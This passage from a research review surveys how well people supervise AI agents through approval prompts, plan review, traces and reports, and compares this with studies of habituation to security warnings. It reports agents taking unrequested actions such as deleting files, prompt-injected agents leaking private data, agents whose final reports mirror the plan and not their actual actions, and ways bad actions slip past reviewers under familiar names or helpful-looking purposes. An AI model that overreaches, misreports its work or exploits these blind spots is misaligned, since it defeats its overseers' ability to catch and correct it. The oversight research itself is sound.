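The call to the airport is for the same trip as the requested actions, costs nothing and can't do much damage. Participants would refuse it only if they held the assistant strictly to its instructions, which nobody had told them to do. Yan asked them to decide as if "supervising a new assistant" and told them there were no right or wrong answers. Most people wouldn't reprimand a new assistant for confirming a flight. Excluding the call raises the catch rate from 60% to 68% for people who saw every action, and from 54% to 60% for those with screening.

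One participant in five allowed a public post about traveling, even though it would reach people outside the conversation and do nothing to get the user to the airport. Deleting the old timesheet is harder to explain as a welcome extra, because it was permanent and unrelated to the trip. Participants had already seen the assistant propose moving an unwanted email to the trash, which was part of the job, so the deletion may have looked like more of the same tidying. This is a guess, because Yan didn't collect reasons for individual decisions.

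*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that users care about whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. People often want things they didn't request, so if they judge prompts by what they wanted, they will approve unrequested actions that look helpful. An attacker who knows this would make a hostile action look helpful too.

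These approvals aren't necessarily mistakes, and Yan's data don't always show whether a participant missed the overreach or noticed it and didn't mind. It helps that Yan had asked everyone before the simulation about eight hypothetical actions, including whether an assistant should read private messages they hadn't asked it to touch. Among people who wrote their own rules, 56 of the later overreach prompts concerned an action the participant had said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one.

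Those 24 approvals are more worrying than the calls to the airport. Still, someone may sincerely answer a specific request for $12 of travel insurance differently from a general question about optional purchases. The approvals would have been more telling if the participants had regretted them afterward.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Most participants didn't use their advance rules to forbid actions, although deciding at leisure what the assistant must never do ought to help with this problem. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them (81%). Sixteen participants chose it for all four categories.

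"Ask" was often the sensible choice. A rule against spending money would have blocked the ride to the airport, while a rule allowing all spending would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. The few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions but also 11 required ones. Participants also had to write the rules before they knew what the assistant would propose, and "ask" looks like a cautious compromise between the other two options.

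The mixture of good and bad actions within a category can't be the whole explanation. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything acceptable, but 23 participants still chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". People seem reluctant to commit themselves even when they have a fairly settled view. In 22 cases, a participant had answered two earlier hypothetical questions about a category the same way, either "do it automatically" both times or "never" both times. Participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases, and chose "ask" in ten.

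"Ask" rules sent 199 of the 245 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved 90% of the overreach actions that ran.

People who wrote rules approved 67% of the prompts they saw, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Their approval rate was the highest of the three groups for all seven actions. This doesn't show that writing rules made people more permissive, because although Yan assigned people to write rules, the participants themselves determined which prompts they would see. For example, 17 of the 23 people who got the prompt about reading private messages approved it (74%). Another ten had ruled the action out in advance and never got the prompt. They would probably have refused it, and the other two groups' figures still include people like them.

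Selection can't explain the whole difference, though. Among all 35 participants, including the two who had allowed access in advance, the assistant read private messages in 19 cases (54%), still well above 35%. Across all seven actions, 60% of overreach ran under people's own rules, compared with 40% when people decided on every action. In Yan's statistical model, that difference is 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the screened group was 14.5 points and was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

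Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, but the group that wrote rules was too small, so Yan recruited more people just for that group. These later recruits, who were not randomly assigned, made up 19 of its 35 members. They didn't create the difference between writing rules and deciding on every action, which was 25 points among first-round participants alone. However, that comparison includes only 16 people who wrote rules.

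Decent evidence suggests that the rule-writing design as a whole let more overreach through, but the reason is unclear. People who have set up safeguards may feel that the dangerous part is over, or they may approve requests because an assistant that stops to ask, as they told it to, seems to be behaving properly. The groups also differed in when people made decisions and which actions ran unseen, and the experiment didn't vary these separately. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so those using the weakest design would have had no particular sense that anything was wrong.

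Yan preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before data collection. The prediction that rules would save time failed because writing them took up much of the time participants saved on prompts. Rules also matched people's earlier preferences no more closely than screening did. The comparison of approval rates at the prompts was exploratory, which is another reason to treat it cautiously.

### Why the two catch rates are so far apart

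Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of bad requests, while Yan's participants caught 59.6% when they decided on every action. One might have expected the testers to catch more, because they had more relevant experience and the actions they reviewed should have been more alarming.

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, in sessions that last 60 seconds according to Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that introduced the game. About 34% of the commands are threats, and the average player caught 66% of them.

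| | Anthropic | Yan, every action | Wauters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | About 34% |
| Other work | Coding | None | None, but a time limit |
| What made a request bad | Clear danger | The task didn't need it | Threat to files, secrets or systems |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% | 66% |
| False refusal rate | Not reported | 5.9% | Reported for some commands |

The game uses commands, as Anthropic's study did, and players caught most of the threats despite severe time pressure. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases an entire disk. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands may differ in difficulty, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. Players knew that threats were coming and had nothing else to do, whereas the testers were working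 on code and had no warning.

The rarity of bad requests could explain much of the gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. In Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, people's criterion for reporting a target rose by about 0.8 when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 2%. If Yan's participants could still distinguish good requests from bad equally well, the same shift would cut their catch rate from 60% to about 29%, which is still twice the testers' rate. Divided attention and the lack of any real stake could plausibly explain the rest, but no experiment on agent approvals has varied these factors one at a time.

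Players in the game often blocked safe commands as well as threats. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time, and one that pointed the agent to a company's internal package source 59% of the time. Wauters singled out these two because players blocked them often, so they aren't typical. Overall, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A developer who blocked this many safe commands at work would probably turn the prompts off.

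How often people miss a threat also depends on the kind of action. The game is better evidence of this than either experiment because its players saw many kinds under the same conditions. They missed 35.0% of commands that reached outside the agent's proper scope, such as reading a file of cloud credentials, which is three times the miss rate for obvious destruction. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script a project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, 64.7% of players approved it even though the agent's history, just above the prompt, displayed the script's contents, which sent data to an outside server. Three threats hidden behind familiar script names had a combined miss rate of 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code.

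Players approved a command whose name looked ordinary, much as Yan's participants approved the airport call because its purpose looked helpful. In both cases, even an attentive person would have found little in the prompt to suspect. Closer attention alone would have helped Anthropic's testers more, if their commands were as obvious as the company believed.

Wauters acknowledges the limits of using a game. Players chose to take part and knew it was a test. The miss rate rose toward the end of a session, which could equally be due to fatigue or to players rushing to score points before time ran out. Repeat players may also have learned the commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment in which 80 volunteers judged both unsafe and legitimate requests, but its purpose was to compare prompt designs.

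### Prompts that arrive with no task behind them

Participants in these studies all supervised an agent that already had a task. No published experiment appears to measure how often people refuse a bad proposal when they have given the agent no task. Users of Dots and Muse often have no request to compare a proposal with, so Yan's 60% may poorly predict what they would do.

The closest tests of how people respond to unrequested proposals use simulated users. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), an agent looks for ways to help and makes unprompted proposals to a language model that plays the user. The simulated user can accept, reject or gather more information. For example, if the agent proposes a meeting based on a new email that the user has seen only as a shortened notification, the user might open the email before deciding. Between 62% and 80% of proposals ended without a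 decision because the simulation stopped after ten turns, while the user was still gathering information. A real person interrupted while busy would probably investigate less than this simulated user.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) studied developers who received unrequested suggestions over five days of work. Of the 15 who completed the study, 27% rated the AI's chat suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. They were more receptive when the suggestions fitted what they expected the AI to do. The study was about usefulness and doesn't show whether these developers would have spotted a harmful suggestion among the good ones.

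## Experiments in which people review an agent's plan or its work

An approval prompt for a single action leaves out most of the job. Someone who sees the whole plan, or a record of everything the agent did, has more to compare with their request and might notice a step that doesn't belong. Researchers have tested how well people review an agent before it starts, while it works and after it finishes.

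### Approving a plan that looks right

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulation: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could check each action before it ran, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people.

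The researchers picked three tasks where the assistant's plan was good and three where it was flawed. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. Each step could become only one action, as a tutorial had explained, so the assistant always left out a transaction.

Participants rated whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, participants expressed distrust in about 13% of answers, both when the plan was flawed and when it was good, according to averages calculated from the published results. If distrust counts as refusal, the catch rate and the false refusal rate are about equal, so d′ is about zero.

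This comparison is a little unfair to the participants because the researchers graded each plan against an ideal one, while participants were predicting the outcome. The flawed credit card plan still produced the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The currency plan is a better test because it failed every time, and only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted it.

Of the 121 people who could edit the assistant's plans, 104 changed at least one plan, and together they deleted steps 394 times. Yet only 10 to 13% of them ended up with both currency transactions done correctly. Editing also made good plans worse. In the alarm task, the assistant got the right result 89 to 95% of the time with its original plan, but 75 to 82% of the time when people could edit it.

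Checking each action helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the assistant usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so nobody could have caught the error by reviewing the plan. Without action checks, 3 to 6% of runs ended correctly. With them, still only 22 to 23% did.

The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model that failed in about a third of runs even when its plan was perfect. Current agents make far fewer such mistakes. The findings about people should carry over better to current agents. He and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the flawed plans because they were tidy and covered most of the request, and newer models write tidier plans. The study is less informative about unrequested actions because the researchers didn't plant any. To spot the currency error, participants had to realize that something would be missing,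 whereas an extra step at least appears on the screen.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data. An agent that leaves the box ticked has agreed to something its user never requested. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one such design. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

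Across the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and worse results in two.

Much of the 85% may be due to Operator itself. In an earlier phase of the study, it avoided 11 of the manipulations without supervision and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervisors did much worse on those five. The table gives the share of participants who avoided each design, and each figure is based on about 11 people.

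| Manipulative design | Working alone | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of the 11 that Operator avoided unaided | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Supervisors often escaped a manipulation without recognizing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This habit is useful if it doesn't stop too many harmless tasks, but the study couldn't measure how often that happens because every website in it contained a manipulation.

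Participants also tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One said of the other products on the page, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative 66% of the time when supervising the agent and 59% of the time when working alone.

The screen showed the agent's plan as text beside the live browser. Eight participants said they kept switching between the two and often missed actions as they did. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which left them less attention for the website.

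### Reading the record of an agent's steps

Reviewing an agent's work afterward removes the time pressure. Many agents keep a trace, a record of their actions and the reasons they gave for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and lets users edit its plan, approve certain actions and read its trace.

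In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two, which reading the log more carefully wouldn't have revealed.

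The second study compared ways to summarize a finished task. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

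In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the trace and compared this display with an ordinary trace. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and two of each four were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display scored higher only because participants rejected two correct answers when using the ordinary trace.

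With the new display, the average time participants took to catch an error fell from 271 to 230 seconds. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. With so few participants, neither effect is certain. The confidence interval for the difference in time includes the possibility of no change, and the interval for the difference in participants' confidence only just excludes it. Green check marks beside the requirements may have reassured people too much. The researchers added one whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, even if the claim was false.

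In *DiLLS* (2026), layered summaries of what a group of agents had done also raised developers' average confidence in the failures they identified, from 3.42 to 4.50. Confidence alone doesn't show whether they were right more often.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) has more encouraging results. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about ten coding traces, and were faster and more accurate with a visual display than with the coding agent's own logs. However, some questions asked them to locate an error or explain its cause, which revealed that there was one, and users don't get that hint from an approval prompt.

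### Checking finished work and final reports

Users may prefer to skip the trace and judge the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the check didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

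Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. Someone who has just caught an agent doing something wrong might therefore review the next request well but the one after it badly.

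People who read only the agent's closing message see much less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. On average, the agent's final report mentioned about one in 11 of its actions. Many of the rest were presumably routine steps, such as opening files, that no developer would want listed. But reports were equally incomplete in sessions that later needed human correction, so developers can't tell from a report's incompleteness that a session needs correcting.

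The study also compared each report with the agent's stated plan and its actions. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of its actions. Someone who approved the plan could then read the report and wrongly conclude that the agent had followed the plan. The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show whether an agent concealed a particular unrequested deletion. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the reports were false, but drew no conclusion because the model checking the claims was far more lenient than a human reader.

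### Compromised agents and three kinds of warning

In these studies, agents mostly made mistakes or met websites designed to mislead visitors. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead tested what happens when an attacker has turned the agent against its user. The 303 participants, who didn't know the study was about security, each worked through three of nine realistic scenarios, such as choosing a candidate to hire, preparing a medical report or answering email. In every scenario, the researchers had tampered with something the agent read, remembered or used as a tool, so the agent gave a skewed answer or did something harmful, such as leaking private information.

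Each participant received one of three warnings: a notice shown once at the start, a small reminder beside every response from the agent, or an alert that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped work until the participant acknowledged it. After finishing all three jobs, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

| Warning | Noticed something, all participants | Technical experts | Others |
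|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Even fewer people could explain what had gone wrong. With the notice at the start, 2.7% correctly identified the attack. With the interrupting alert, the figure appears to be 17.2%, though Li and colleagues label it inconsistently.

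Many participants were absorbed in the job, like the distracted supervisors in research on complacency. Only 24% of those who got the opening notice spotted it. One technology worker missed the warnings because "I was more focused on solving problems." High stakes didn't help much either. Participants rated the medical scenario the most serious of the nine, but only 7.3% noticed anything odd in it. About three-quarters of all participants felt sure beforehand that they could spot problems with AI, but the more confident ones did no better than the others.

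The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. It raised the share of people who noticed something wrong from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel options and from 9.3% to 15% for email. But among people who noticed nothing wrong, those who had seen reminders or alerts often ended up trusting the agent more. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

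These percentages count everyone who later answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual. They are not catch rates, because nobody had to refuse anything. Some people may have noticed a problem and forgotten it, while others may have begun to doubt the agent only when they read the question. The alert also told people that something was suspicious, so some of the 25% may simply have remembered the alert. Every scenario contained an attack, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with these figures.

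The paper also reports two different sets of group sizes, with 101, 103 and 99 people in the methods section but 183, 60 and 60 in the results tables. The overall rate of 14.1% fits the second set, but such uneven groups are hard to reconcile with the balanced random assignment that the researchers describe. With either set, the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that interrupting people works better than reminding them. There is stronger evidence that both work better than a single notice at the start.

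The lower rates among technical experts are also uncertain, because the gaps are only three to four percentage points and the smallest group had 21 experts. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the output and take the process behind it for granted. Skill did seem to help in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these two groups had only six or seven people each. Both findings could be right, because knowing Python helps someone find an error in Python code but may do little to make them wonder whether an attacker has tampered with the agent's sources.

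### The case for and against plan approval

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approval of individual actions is already strained by approval fatigue, and it lists plan review among the alternatives. With plan review, a job with 12 actions might need one decision instead of 12. The user makes that decision while the request is still fresh in their mind and before the agent has done anything that would need undoing.

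A plan also lets users see each action in context. A third of Yan's participants approved the deletion of an old work timesheet when they decided on every action, but that deletion might look stranger in a list of steps for getting to the airport. Users can improve a plan as well as accept or reject it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who revise plans with their agents to avoid mistakes the developers foresee.

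Bad requests are also more common when people approve whole plans instead of single actions. If 1% of actions are bad and they occur independently, about 11% of 12-action plans contain at least one. Reviewers who know this should be more willing to refuse. But they now have to find the bad action among 12, which is harder than judging one action by itself, and a single lapse of attention lets the whole plan through.

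An unrequested step can seem more acceptable when the rest of the plan is sensible. If 11 steps are sensible and the twelfth uploads the user's files to an unfamiliar address, the plan as a whole still looks like a reasonable way to do the job. People who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps accepted wrong answers for much the same reason. Users also have more reason to approve a plan if the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", because they have to give up 11 useful steps to block one. Letting them delete a single step would solve this, although people who edit plans sometimes remove things they need.

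Other problems don't appear in the plan, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't catch them there. A vague step can hide a harmful detail, as "remove leftover files" would have done in the untidy folder. An agent may also make a bad choice while carrying out a good plan, as with the trip to Japan, or read a prompt injection only after the user has approved the plan.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends showing the plan first and asking again before any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the job's ordinary scope. This combination is sensible because the second prompt can show the exact file or address that the plan left vague, but it still depends on people noticing the problem. He and colleagues came closest to testing it, though their participants checked every action, not just the risky ones. People who could both edit the plan and check each action got the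 right result in 56% of tasks, compared with 54% for those who could do neither, but the difference was not statistically significant.

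## Experiments and field data on repeated security warnings

A second prompt before a risky step helps only if the user still reads it after clicking through many that looked the same. Researchers have studied this problem for much longer with security warnings, such as a browser's notice that a website may be dangerous. They have tracked people's attention to warnings over minutes, days and weeks, and browser makers have recorded users' responses to millions of real warnings.

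### Habituation and the choice to ignore

In Herley's account, users skip security advice because the burden of following it outweighs the benefit. Habituation requires no such reasoning, or even awareness. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, describes it as the simplest form of learning, in which people and other animals filter out whatever hasn't mattered before. The paper distinguishes it from habit, a learned action that a cue sets off, such as clicking Allow whenever a box appears. Either can occur without the other. For example, a user might barely glance at a familiar warning and still respond safely, because they recognize it and decided long ago what to do.

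People may ignore a warning because of habituation or because they have decided that most warnings are false alarms, and asking them why doesn't settle which. In a 2012 laboratory study that Vance and colleagues summarize, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. That answer fits both explanations. A better test is to change a warning's appearance but keep its content the same. A red background gives people little reason to reconsider if they have decided that warnings aren't worth heeding. If the new look brings their attention back, habituation was probably at least part of the problem.

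### Five days in a brain scanner

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The decline was greater for security warnings than for ordinary software screens, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), which summarizes this work.

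One session can't show whether attention recovers, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the content was. The images included 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half appeared in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also added new images every day to separate habituation from general tiredness.

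An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where a person's gaze comes to rest. The average fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repeat of a warning, or roughly 0.76 over three repeats. People regained 0.37 overnight, about half of the loss, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.23). The brain scans also showed overnight recovery, except before the last day. When warnings changed their appearance, fixations fell about a third more slowly within a day but recovered no better between days.

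Participants kept rating the images and rated the warnings as more serious than the other screens, so they were still doing the task even as they looked less. However, fewer fixations could mean that people need less time to identify something familiar. To find out whether habituation makes people less safe, researchers had to measure what they do.

### Three weeks of app permissions

For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and told students that an outside company ran it. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three of ten apps to install on their own phones and review. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The instructions listed four permissions that the students had to refuse: charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling their browsing data. Everyone had to pass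 a quiz on these before starting.

The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 permission lists a day, and about 37% of the lists included a forbidden permission. At the start, students refused 87% of the lists with a forbidden permission. By the end, students whose lists always looked the same refused 55% of these lists, while those whose lists changed in appearance refused 76%.

These students knew exactly what to look for and saw it often, so ignorance or rarity can't explain why they refused less often over time. They also saw far fewer prompts than a coding agent can produce in an hour. In the study's statistical model, the odds of refusing fell by about 2.7% with each list a student had seen, or 1.2% if the lists changed. The odds roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, but the evidence for this recovery is weak and would just miss the usual threshold for significance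 in a two-sided test.

Changing the appearance still helped on the fifteenth and last day, though students in that group had become less careful too. The researchers made 16 designs and switched each student to a different set of four every four days to keep the lists novel.

Installing a forbidden app never harmed anyone, and refusing one meant finding another app to review. Students could therefore have learned that refusing wasted time and chosen to ignore the warnings, rather than become habituated to them. Vance and colleagues reply that students who saw changing lists faced the same conditions but stayed more careful. This is good evidence that habituation contributed to the other group's 32-point fall, but it doesn't show how much. The article also doesn't report how often students refused harmless apps, so we can't tell whether the changing designs helped them distinguish harmless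 apps from forbidden ones.

### From harmless boxes to important ones

People may also ignore a new warning because it resembles dialogs they routinely dismiss. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, found signs of this in a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They varied the wording and buttons of a dialog asking for consent. Fewer people agreed when the request was polite or the buttons presented the decision as voluntary. The more the dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. More than half of users answered in under eight seconds, too little time to read the text. These users had sought out a privacy tool, so most computer users would probably be no more careful.

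Böhme and Köpsell suspected that years of license agreements had trained people to accept anything similar, but they couldn't control what users had seen before. Vance, Eargle and colleagues controlled this exposure in an experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*. They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a notification about their score. Each person saw one security warning, either after the first picture and before any notifications, or after dismissing 14 notifications. The table gives approximate click-through rates (the share of people who went ahead despite the warning), calculated from the published regression.

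| Warning | Resemblance to the notification | No notifications first | After 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program | Low | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Low | 13% | 8% |

The odds of clicking through the location warning were 2.6 times as high after the notifications (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). For the extension warning, the odds were 1.95 times as high, but this increase was statistically reliable only in a one-sided test. The odds did not change reliably for either of the warnings that looked different.

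To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People dismissed the duck no faster after 14 notifications than after none, so they weren't just rushing through everything. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned where to click, which would also have the most effect on warnings that looked like the notifications. A follow-up with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which the carry-over occurred again. Making warnings look different or require a different response reduced it.

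This is a concern for approval prompts because an agent's prompt for a harmful action usually has exactly the same layout and buttons as its prompts for routine actions, while the location warning only resembled the notifications.

### Forcing attention to the decisive detail

Designers can draw people's attention to the one part of a warning that matters instead of changing the whole box. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) called features that do this attractors. They paid people to review online games, one of which appeared to need Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. An installation dialog named the publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". Participants thought the website belonged to someone other than the researchers and didn't know the study was about security.

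Across 24 versions of the experiment, 2,277 people reached the dialog. Some saw the real publisher and others the fake one, so the results include both a catch rate and a false refusal rate. The table shows both rates for five of the designs, with d′ calculated from them.

| Dialog | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 37% | 0.1 |
| Extra pop-up asking people to look at the publisher | 45% | 32% | 0.4 |
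| Publisher in yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 0.6 |
| Moving highlight, with a five-second delay | 69% | 40% | 0.7 |
| User must retype the publisher's name | 68% | 40% | 0.7 |

With the ordinary dialog, people refused the fake publisher hardly more often than the real one. The better attractors raised refusals of the fake publisher by about 30 percentage points and refusals of the real one by only three or four, so they mainly helped people tell the two apart. Refusals of the real publisher were high partly because some people didn't want to install a plugin at all.

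Making people retype the publisher's name sharply reduced installs of a fake plugin by people who hadn't noticed the name, but it didn't prevent installs by people who seemed to have read it. With the ordinary dialog, 53 of 87 people installed the plugin, and 44 of those couldn't pick out its publisher from a list afterward. When people had to retype the name, 31 of 96 installed the plugin, and only eight of those couldn't identify the publisher. The other 23 had apparently noticed the name's odd spelling and gone ahead. In pilot tests, people who went ahead despite noticing the spelling often said that their antivirus software made them feel safe.

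In a second, less encouraging experiment with 573 people, a game requested permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. With the moving highlight and a five-second delay, people refused 73% of the dangerous requests and 64% of the harmless ones. Doubling the delay raised these figures to 81% and 76%. The longer delay seems to have made people more likely to refuse both kinds of request, though each group had fewer than 40 people.

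Participants in both experiments saw their dialog only once. For the third, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same dialog repeatedly in a task that they expected to last five minutes. The highlighted field at first contained only a count of the dialogs they had dismissed, then changed to an instruction to click "No". Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow-on-black text, which had worked well on people new to the dialog, barely helped, at 15%. With attractors that blocked the "Yes" button until people waited, swiped across the field or retyped its text, 43 to 73% responded correctly.

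So a forced step can keep working through many repetitions, at least for a few minutes. This experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to swipe without reading after weeks of practice. Retyping should be harder to do without thinking, but it was the slowest design, and people would hardly tolerate it dozens of times a day. The researchers suggested reserving it for decisions where a mistake would be especially serious. Similarly, *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), which has people complete small tasks about the address of a link in an email, recommends using the tasks only occasionally.

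Everyone in the third experiment had seen the dialog many times before the field changed. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues later pointed out in *Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It* that the design therefore couldn't measure how much harm the repetition had done. Their 2014 follow-up varied how often the dialog appeared. According to Vance and colleagues' review, more frequent exposure cut the share of people who noticed the change right away to about a third.

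### What users do with real browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) showed that people don't ignore every warning. They analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They also clicked through a third of Firefox's certificate warnings, the kind Herley discussed, but 70.2% of Chrome's.

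False alarms probably explain some of these differences, because people seem to have learned which warnings to believe. Browsers warn about malware and phishing when a site is on a list of known threats, so these warnings are usually right. Herley found that most certificate warnings are false alarms.

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, even though much the same problems triggered the warnings in both browsers. Firefox required several clicks to get past a warning and saved the decision by default, so people didn't see the same warning on their next visit. Chrome required one click and showed the warning again each time. The two browsers also had different users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings' design.

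Chrome users also showed signs of habituation. They clicked through the most common certificate error more often and faster than rarer ones. Of those who clicked through any certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds.

A later field experiment at Google isolated the effect of design. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make it clearer and to steer people toward leaving the site. They concluded that users still didn't understand the warning well, but nearly 30% more users chose the safe option. Because the designers knew which option was safer, they could steer users toward it even without making the warning well understood.

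Timing also affects whether people heed security messages. According to slides Vance presented at a USENIX conference, people disregarded messages 80% of the time on average when the messages interrupted something demanding, such as typing or watching a video, and 36% of the time when they arrived at a better moment. An agent could likewise hold its prompts until the user pauses, though its own work would have to wait.

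### Formal wording

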